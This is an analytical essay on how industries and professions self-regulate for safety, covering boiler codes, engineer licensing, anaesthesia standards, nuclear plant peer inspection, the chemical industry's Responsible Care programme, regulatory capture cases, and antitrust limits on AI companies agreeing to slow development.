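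Exemptions from licensing grew while exemptions from the boiler laws shrank, probably because of what employers wanted. Manufacturers wanted the boiler code to bind their competitors, and insurers wanted boilers inspected. Few companies had a similar reason to want licensed employees, who might cost more and would have a duty to the licensing board as well as to their employer.

### The BART engineers and the limits of a code of ethics

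Engineers without a licence may still belong to a professional society with a code of ethics. The worst penalty such a society can impose is usually expulsion, which in most cases doesn't stop anyone from working.

The early codes did little for public safety. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers made protecting the interests of a client or employer the engineer's first professional obligation. Some societies also banned competitive bidding, which protected engineers' fees. By the mid-1970s leading codes required engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. This made it clear that engineers should put the public first when an employer wants to ignore a danger, but it gave employers no reason to listen to them.

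Three engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, discovered this at the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), which was building a rail system around San Francisco. They worked on the automatic system that would control the trains. They thought that the contractor was not testing it properly and that BART was not supervising the contractor closely enough. When their managers did not act, they took their concerns to a member of BART's board, who made them public. The board sided with management. The engineers at first denied their involvement, but BART identified them and dismissed all three in March 1972.

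BART began carrying passengers that September. On 2 October a train failed to stop at Fremont station, ran off the end of the track and injured several people. A faulty component had caused the control system to speed the train up instead of slowing it down. The engineers had not predicted this fault, but better testing might have caught it. California's legislative analyst later also criticised the system's safety.

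The engineers sued for $875,000. In 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose predecessor had put employers first in 1912, submitted a brief to the court. It argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, and that an employer breaks the contract by dismissing an engineer for fulfilling that duty. If a court had accepted this argument, professional ethics would have become part of engineers' contracts without legislation, and even an unlicensed engineer could have used them against an employer.

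No court ruled on the argument. The engineers settled for a reported $75,000 between them, partly because their earlier denials weakened their case. IEEE gave them an award in 1978. The code brought them support from their profession only after they had lost their jobs, and all three had trouble finding new ones. One settlement can't show how courts would have treated other engineers, but this one shows how much engineers can lose by following a code of ethics that their employer has no obligation to respect.

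### Software engineers turn down the licence

In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers as a separate discipline. The licensing board wanted to protect the public, but some people thought it was acting too soon. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999) describes a proposal that the board should first make sure that a national examination existed and that accredited degree programmes had run long enough to produce qualified applicants. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1353* would have stopped the board from issuing the new licences until it had carried out an advisory committee's recommendations.

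The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, had been helping to develop a licensing examination, but it withdrew in May 1999 after a panel of its members concluded that no form of licensing then available could assure public safety. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that a structural engineer can check a building against a building code, but software had no such code, and researchers didn't yet know enough about the structure of programs to write one. ACM feared that a licence would reassure the public without making software safer. A minority of the panel thought that licensing was inevitable and that ACM should help improve it.

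Some members of ACM's council also suspected the licensing bodies' motives. Fewer people were entering traditional engineering than software, and bodies funded by engineers' fees could see programmers as a new source of income. ACM had its own interests to protect, because the licence would have restricted members who worked as consultants.

The technical objection was serious. ASME's committee could build on more than twenty years of construction standards from insurers and manufacturers, and software examiners had nothing comparable. But ACM was also asking for more than Texas had required of other engineers, whom the state had licensed for decades without any examination. Hardly any profession could be licensed if states first needed a test that guaranteed safe work.

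The industrial exemption was a more practical problem. ACM pointed out that the Texas scheme applied to consultants but not to employees of the companies that made safety-critical systems. A programmer at a medical device manufacturer could therefore ignore it, even though their mistakes might kill someone.

Four years after Texas introduced the licence, the Rice professors judged that it had made practically no difference, good or bad. None of their students had ever asked about it. The professors had opposed licensing from the start and were pleased with the result, but later events suggest they were right about the lack of interest.

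Supporters tried again with a national examination in software engineering. Ten state licensing boards wrote in favour of it, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing examinations that states use, first offered it in 2013. The Texas board, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and two IEEE organisations helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

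Only 81 people took the examination in its first five sittings, about 16 a year, and 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NCEES reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 it decided to discontinue this one, and it offered the examination for the last time in April 2019.

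## What makes members of a profession or industry comply?

Few software engineers took the licensing examination, because hardly any of them needed a licence to work. Self-regulation schemes in anaesthesia, nuclear power and chemicals had much wider reach, and researchers have tried to establish whether each made the work safer. The anaesthesia scheme probably did. The nuclear scheme is widely admired, but its effect is hard to test. Joining the chemicals scheme may have led members to pollute more.

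### A question from the hospitals' insurer

Anaesthetists often use a machine to breathe for the patient. If a tube comes loose and nobody notices, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. In 1982, the ABC television documentary *The Deep Sleep* alarmed Americans about such accidents. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* lists the documentary among the causes of reform, along with the high cost of malpractice insurance and Jeffrey Cooper's study of anaesthesia safety in the late 1970s.

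Harvard's teaching hospitals insured themselves against malpractice claims, and their insurer wanted to know whether anaesthetists could prevent the worst accidents. A committee from the anaesthesia departments of nine hospitals reviewed past claims and incidents. According to a digest of its work, Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues' *From the Literature* (1987), the committee concluded that closer monitoring would help significantly.

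The hospitals adopted the committee's standards in mid-1985. An anaesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and keep the heart's electrical activity on display. The most important rule was to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, using at least one of several listed methods for each. Every anaesthesia machine needed an oxygen analyser, and patients on a ventilator needed a monitor that would detect a disconnected tube.

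The Harvard committee made its monitoring standards compulsory because it thought such basic precautions too important to leave as guidelines. It expected resistance but met none, according to the original paper, *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). The standards cost little to follow, and most anaesthetists probably believed they already met them, although insurance data from across the country included many accident cases in which nobody had done even this basic monitoring. Doctors also had reason to fear that someone else would write the rules if they didn't. The American Society of Anesthesiologists soon adopted national standards that covered many of the same points.

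The insurer did not need to punish anyone. It mainly provided information, since serious accidents were too rare for one hospital to learn much from its own. The hospitals also bore the cost of their own claims, so they kept much of the money they saved by preventing an accident, but the firms in the free-rider example got back only a fifth of what they spent on safety.

### Eleven accidents in a million

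John Eichhorn, who led the work on the standards, later counted the accidents reported to the insurer. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, an American review of the evidence, gives his figures. Between 1976 and 1988 the nine hospitals gave more than a million anaesthetics and had 11 major accidents during surgery caused solely by anaesthesia. Eight were preventable accidents in which the patient had not received enough air or oxygen. Only one accident happened after the hospitals adopted the standards.

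The apparent improvement after mid-1985 was large but not statistically significant. If the hospitals treated similar numbers of patients each year and the 11 accidents had fallen at random over the 13 years, about three would have come after mid-1985, and the chance of one or none would have been about one in six. Two more accidents in the later period would have erased the apparent improvement.

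A randomised trial could not easily settle the question either, because accidents are so rare. The review cites a trial with 20,802 patients, which is very large by medical standards, but at Harvard's overall rate one would expect only about 0.25 accidents among that many patients.

Supporters often quote a much bigger improvement, from one anaesthesia death in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* traces these figures to a review that gave no data on their statistical significance. The figures also can't apply to Harvard, where major accidents of the kind Eichhorn counted were already much rarer than one in 10,000 before the standards. Anaesthesia probably became safer in these years, but anaesthetists were also getting better equipment, including the pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor that measures oxygen in the blood. The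 standards encouraged them to use such equipment, so the effects of the standards and the equipment are hard to separate.

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict regulation, but it also told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a board made up mainly of their chief executives.

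The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two reviewing their findings. They examined maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators respond to events in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

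INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, an honor one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. Executives sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant, since a serious accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry.

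A bad grade also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the industry, charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. Like the boiler insurers, NEIL pays for the damage if an inspector misses something. It also requires its policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight, and when the commission wrote, none had ever left. This requirement makes it expensive for members to escape INPO's pressure by resigning.

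INPO has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or take away its licence. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

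According to industry slides published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute, some member utilities challenged INPO during its first five years. In response, senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits INPO with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. He explains well how the pressure worked, but it is harder to show how much INPO added. Every utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC was also tightening its oversight in the same period, and operators were gaining experience.

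INPO's grades are of limited help. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent, or seven to ten sites, a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. This may mean that the worst plants improved, or that INPO became reluctant to give its lowest grade. The absence of another meltdown is reassuring, but meltdowns, like Harvard's accidents, were already too rare beforehand for this to prove much.

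The best-known near miss came in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC estimated that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), which is often critical of the NRC, treats the incident as a failure of the NRC's oversight. INPO's regular inspections had not prevented the damage either.

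An NRC team had inspected the management of the same plant, Davis-Besse, in the summer of 1984, but did not foresee the series of equipment failures that followed. The NRC responded by examining hardware more closely, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. NRC staff had considered INPO's inspections similar to this team's but more thorough. Inspectors from either organization could therefore find a plant well managed and still miss failing equipment.

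### The case against secrecy

The public doesn't see INPO's reports. NRC inspectors at the plants must read them, but under the 1990 rules they could not keep copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. INPO told GAO that publicity would make plant staff less candid. It also thought utilities would become defensive and do only what the law required.

Critics reply that secrecy shields a failing plant from public pressure and may let the regulator do less. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's inspections in place of its own. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided against a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved a type of relief valve that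 had given trouble at three plants. The public could look up reports of individual events, but not the warning that other plants might have the same problem. These cases were few compared with the roughly 180 notices the NRC published in those two years, but GAO recommended that it publish all such notices.

Public Citizen, a consumer group opposed to nuclear power, obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993. It compared 56 of them with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The shortcomings INPO found ranged from rusted components to unrealistic emergency drills, and the NRC's reports mentioned fewer than half of them (Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). Some of this gap is to be expected, because INPO's standards are higher than the legal minimum and a plant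 can fall short of them without breaking a rule. But people living near a plant had no way to tell which shortcomings broke a rule and which did not.

The leak also counts in INPO's favour, because its inspectors were evidently willing to write down faults that their colleagues in the industry would not have wanted the public to read. Secrecy probably makes the inspections more honest, but it also makes INPO's own performance nearly impossible for outsiders to judge.

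### Responsible Care and the velvet glove

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had adopted it by the end of 1989. Its members worried about their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another.

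Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that competitors can agree on.

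In 1992, a campaign group tested members' openness by phoning 192 facilities and asking nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. About 19 facilities answered all nine, based on the percentages in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

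The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at roughly their pre-programme pace. The companies that joined were on average larger, better known and more polluting for their size than those that did not.

This last fact complicates the comparison, because dirty companies may differ from clean ones in other ways. King and Lenox ran a second analysis that controlled for any lasting differences between firms. The estimated effect of membership was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. This analysis could use only data from firms that joined or left during the period to estimate the effect, and there were few of them. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members'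 progress, but much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, took a different approach to the problem of who joins. If a company faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would make its plant in Louisiana a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana. They used outside pressures like this to estimate the effect of membership itself. The method could mislead if the company applied what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

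Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress. The size of the increase is less certain than the finding that membership did not reduce pollution. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, also found no improvement among members, but it found a 7 to 9 per cent increase in air pollution per employee only in some versions of the analysis.

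Members may have polluted more because the programme protected them from criticism. King and Lenox suggest that membership can work like insurance, since a company accused of carelessness can reply that it follows the industry's code. A company that feels safer has less reason to spend money on pollution control.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents at chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members also tended to run more hazardous plants. After allowing for this and for the reasons firms joined, they estimated that membership prevented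 about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

Such a large effect deserves some caution. It was significant only at the 10 per cent level, looser than the usual standard, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. An alternative analysis, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

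One explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution is what each costs the company. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the company may gain little from it, especially if the chemical is unregulated.

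The improvement may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association had accepted that the programme needed outside checks. When reporters asked about King and Lenox's findings that year, an industry spokesman replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005 members needed certification from independent auditors, renewed every three years.

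Third-party certification was close to what many critics had asked for, but it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

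A likely reason is that the auditors were certifying a management system, and a company can have a good procedure for setting and reviewing targets but still choose easy ones. Andrew King has written that his work with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The research may well have helped bring about certification, but the later studies give little reason to think certification made plants cleaner or safer.

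### Penalties or self-interest?

The table compares the schemes as they worked before the chemical industry required certification.

| | Anaesthesia | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assessed performance | Hospitals and their insurer | INPO's inspectors | The companies themselves |
| Cost of falling short | Malpractice claims | A bad grade, higher premiums, action by the NRC | Embarrassment among peers |
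| Competitors outside the scheme | Not a serious problem | None | More than 1,300 firms |
| Measured result | Fewer accidents, but too few to be sure | No comparison group | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents |

King and Lenox favour penalties as the explanation. They suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate and punish companies, as the NRC could. Neil Gunningham similarly argues, in a study of Responsible Care for the Criminology Research Council, that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free riders to comply. The NIH Guidelines also fit this view, because researchers who disliked them still needed their grants.

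But a lack of penalties can't fully explain what happened in the chemical industry, because the same companies, in the same association and under the same scheme without penalties, seem to have reduced accidents but not pollution. If the accident finding is right, such a scheme can still change what members do when the change costs little and benefits them. The Harvard standards are consistent with this, since they cost little and saved the hospitals money. Comparing accidents and pollution within one industry is more informative than comparing different industries because so much else stays the same, although different government agencies regulate the two.

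Members of both the nuclear and the chemical schemes faced peer pressure. The oil spill commission thought this pressure mattered more to Responsible Care, the chemical scheme, than the formal power to expel members. If so, the pressure was still too weak to reduce pollution. Nuclear executives had better information to act on because they heard grades from independent inspectors, while chemical executives mostly heard one another's self-assessments. Certification might have closed this gap if the auditors had graded results.

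Nuclear utilities faced the grades, the insurer and the regulator together, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed to compliance. There were also few utilities, and government regulation limited competition between them, so one that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a rival that spent less. Chemical companies had no such protection from competition. In 1990 only 130 of the roughly 1,500 firms that King and Lenox studied belonged to Responsible Care, although they owned about a third of the facilities.

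INPO's early history might help separate some of these causes. The NRC oversaw the plants from the beginning, but INPO gained much of its authority only after members had challenged it for several years. If the plants improved mainly after that change, INPO's own powers probably mattered. If they improved just as quickly before it, the regulator or the memory of Three Mile Island would be a better explanation. Testing this would require plant-by-plant records from the early 1980s, but INPO's inspection reports from those years are confidential.

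## How do safety rules come to serve those who write them?

Responsible Care required little of chemical companies and may have given them some protection from criticism. Other practitioners have gained more from safety rules. A manufacturer used the boiler code against a rival, and engineers defended a ban on price competition as a safety measure. Critics of Asilomar say the biologists defined the danger so narrowly that they kept control of the issue. The evidence of capture is much stronger for the manufacturer than for the biologists.

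### A letter about a boiler part

A low-water fuel cutoff stops the fuel to a boiler when the water gets too low, before the boiler can overheat or explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the American market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s. M&M's cutoff used a float that sank with the water. Hydrolevel's used a fixed probe with a short time delay, so that it didn't cut the fuel whenever the bubbling water briefly dipped below the probe. Early in 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, an M&M customer, switched to Hydrolevel.

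The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what M&M did next. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code for heating boilers. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the Hartford boiler insurance company. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. The letter went out under the name of another M&M vice president.

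As was routine, ASME's staff secretary passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who then answered a question he had helped to write. He treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", so he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The secretary signed it without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery on 29 April 1971.

Hardin answered that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. But the code required only that the fuel stop by the time the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, and a device with a delay could meet that requirement if its probe was mounted high enough. M&M told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

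Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer, and in March 1972 it demanded a correction. The complaint went to the same subcommittee, which James chaired by the time ASME dealt with the matter. In June ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the "intent" of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel still had trouble selling its device. After *The Wall Street Journal* described the company's situation in 1974, another ASME committee investigated and decided that all the society's officials had acted properly. The committee never discovered that James had helped draft the inquiry. He revealed this in March 1975, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

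This case comes unusually close to the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. The code's text provides a baseline, Hardin's reading departed from it, and M&M acted deliberately. In a November 1973 memo, an M&M executive recommended keeping James on because he was skilled at getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping M&M win more than 70 per cent of the market. People who recommend a colleague tend to exaggerate, but the memo suggests that the 1971 letter was not an isolated lapse.

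### Why ASME had to pay

Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and in May 1982 the Supreme Court upheld its liability by a vote of 6 to 3.

Five of the justices agreed on a broad rule, under which ASME was responsible because Hardin had appeared to speak for it, even if it had not approved his letter and gained nothing from it. They reasoned that a society liable only for what it approved would do best to know as little as possible about what its volunteers did. Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and thought it might protect itself by refusing to answer them. The trial judge had awarded more than $7 million, which an appeals court found excessive, and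 the parties eventually settled for $4.75 million.

ASME had already changed its procedures before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled. By 1980 it was publishing all written inquiries about its codes together with its replies. In a few instances its reviewers found technical errors in a reply, and ASME published a correction. The Court took the new procedures as evidence that a society can act against such abuses. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and the publicity were enough to prompt the change.

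### The ban on competitive bidding

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted an ethics rule against competitive bidding. Members could not give clients price information that would let them compare engineers before choosing one. If a client insisted, the engineer had to try to change the client's procedure and, if that failed, withdraw. The client was supposed to choose on background and reputation, and only then discuss the fee. The federal government sued in 1972 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

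NSPE replied that the ban protected the public. Designing an efficient structure takes more testing and calculation than designing a wasteful one, so an engineer who had won a job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on the design. The building would then cost more, or might be dangerous. The argument is plausible, but in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether it was true.

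Judges assess many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", considering only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. NSPE's ban could improve safety in the way NSPE described only by keeping fees higher than bidding would, so its defence confirmed the government's case. The justices added that Congress had already decided that competition generally improves safety and quality as well as price. If danger to the public were an excuse, the makers of cars, drugs and aircraft parts could all use it, and little would remain of the law. An industry that thinks competition is harmful must ask Congress for an exemption.

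The decision therefore doesn't show that the engineers were insincere or even wrong. NSPE's safety argument does look weaker because, until 1968, it let members bid for work abroad where local practice required it, even though bad design is just as dangerous there. But Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by a method much like NSPE's. A client may have good reasons to put reputation before price, but engineers are not allowed to agree among themselves to impose that choice on every client.

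NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) records that the society deleted its ban on competitive bidding from its code. A court order also barred it from officially calling competitive bidding unethical. Individual engineers could still refuse to quote a price, and the society could ask the court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In 2021 the justices relied on the decision again in a case about payments to college athletes, and repeated that exceptions are for Congress to decide.

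### Can AI companies agree to slow down?

AI companies have now run into the same law. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to cooperate on slowing AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) notes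 that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The justices drew the same line for engineers in 1978.

The legal risk depends on how companies design a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a company stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other companies stop work on similar models. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this would carry little risk if each company decided for itself. It would be riskier if each signed a contract with the same auditor, who ran the tests and triggered the pauses. A formal agreement among the companies would be riskiest, because judges might treat it as an agreement to limit output, which is illegal whatever the reason. Commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.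 Two of the six conditions for a lasting norm, checkable compliance and sanctions, can therefore increase the companies' legal risk.

Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't customers. That seems optimistic, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, and this didn't help NSPE in court.

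On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill to give antitrust protection to companies that share information or coordinate delays in order to reduce certain AI risks, such as help with making biological weapons. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The article calls abuse highly unlikely, but the people who wrote it had developed an earlier version of the proposal. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

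Many people suspect the companies' motives. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, as M&M did.

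Guidance would be easier than a statute to withdraw if companies abused it. But as Just Security points out, guidance wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits, so it would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing. If companies are to make binding agreements about their pace, a narrow statute with advance notice looks like the better choice.

### What Asilomar left out

The agenda of the 1975 Asilomar conference covered laboratory accidents but not biological weapons or the effects of genetic engineering on society. Critics including Susan Wright, a historian of science, and Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy, argue that this turned a public question into a technical one, which kept control with scientists. Schäfer and Low, in *Self-Governance for Climate Engineering Research*, agree that the 1970s debate focused narrowly on technical risks. They conclude that climate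 engineering researchers can't copy the biologists' approach, because people already see climate engineering research as a social and political matter.

Defenders of the narrow agenda argue convincingly that it made agreement possible at the meeting. Ranking experiments by risk helped the scientists get past their disagreements about containment, and they could hardly have ranked effects on society the same way. But this doesn't explain why the agenda stayed narrow for years afterwards. NIH's advisory committee took up human genetic engineering only after a presidential commission had raised it.

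The agenda also determined what evidence could justify loosening the rules. The reassuring findings about *E. coli* K-12 answered the question the biologists had asked at Asilomar, but they had no bearing on whether someone might use gene splicing to make a weapon.

It is hard to say whether this was capture. The biologists benefited from keeping control, but they didn't depart from any earlier, broader policy. The residents of Cambridge, who had no research to protect, also settled on containment rules. Critics can show what the organisers left out, but not what a wider meeting would have decided.

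### Do the remedies work?

A common remedy is to balance a committee between different interests. ASME's subcommittee had some balance on paper, since its chairman, Hardin, worked for an insurer. But the conglomerate International Telephone and Telegraph owned a controlling interest in that insurer and bought M&M within a year. Balance would have made little difference anyway, because Hardin could answer the letter alone.

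There is better evidence that it helps to publish decisions. Hydrolevel lost months because it did not know about the letter, and ASME's reviewers caught some errors once they had to publish their replies. But publication would not have revealed who drafted the inquiry. The rule that biosafety committees must post their minutes is too recent to provide much evidence.

Hydrolevel's complaint amounted to an appeal, and it failed because James helped decide it. ASME's later investigation also failed, although it involved a different committee. The facts came out only through a newspaper and a Senate hearing. This is only one case, but it suggests that the people who hear appeals need to be independent of the society and able to question witnesses.

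Public members have a mixed record. The ones NIH added to its advisory committee in 1978 did not slow the loosening of the rules, but that doesn't mean they failed, because the evidence supported looser rules. They probably did more to make the decisions credible than to change them.

Some states review each new edition of the boiler code, but this would not have stopped Hardin, because he misinterpreted the code without changing its text. Government approval is more useful against rules that are self-serving as written, such as the bidding ban. Officials may still approve a rule that suits the profession, as Congress did when it chose a similar method for hiring engineers, but voters can hold them responsible for it.

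Liability has the clearest documented effect, since ASME changed its procedures in response to Hydrolevel's suit. Powell feared that damages would cripple societies like ASME, but the boiler code continued to spread after the ruling.

### Does capture help a rule last?

Capture does not always discredit a rule and shorten its life. M&M could hurt Hydrolevel only because customers respected the boiler code, so M&M had every reason to want the code to last. When the justices ruled, 46 states had adopted it. Insurers, inspectors and honest manufacturers also depended on it, so its survival shows only that some capture did not destroy it. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the capture was weak, because the code still did far more good than having no code would have.

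The bidding ban more directly served the engineers who wrote it, and there is little sign that it was fading before the government sued. The trial judge found that NSPE and its members actively policed it. Members had less reason to cheat than the firms in the free-rider example, because the ban protected their fees. The ban ended because outsiders could challenge it in court, as they had challenged the dress designers' guild.

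Insiders' self-interest can therefore sustain a rule while giving outsiders a reason to attack it. But not every private benefit is suspect. The manufacturers who backed a single boiler code stood to profit by keeping weak boilers off the market, whereas M&M profited by keeping out a device that could have met the code.

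## Which norms faded or were overtaken, and what did they lack?

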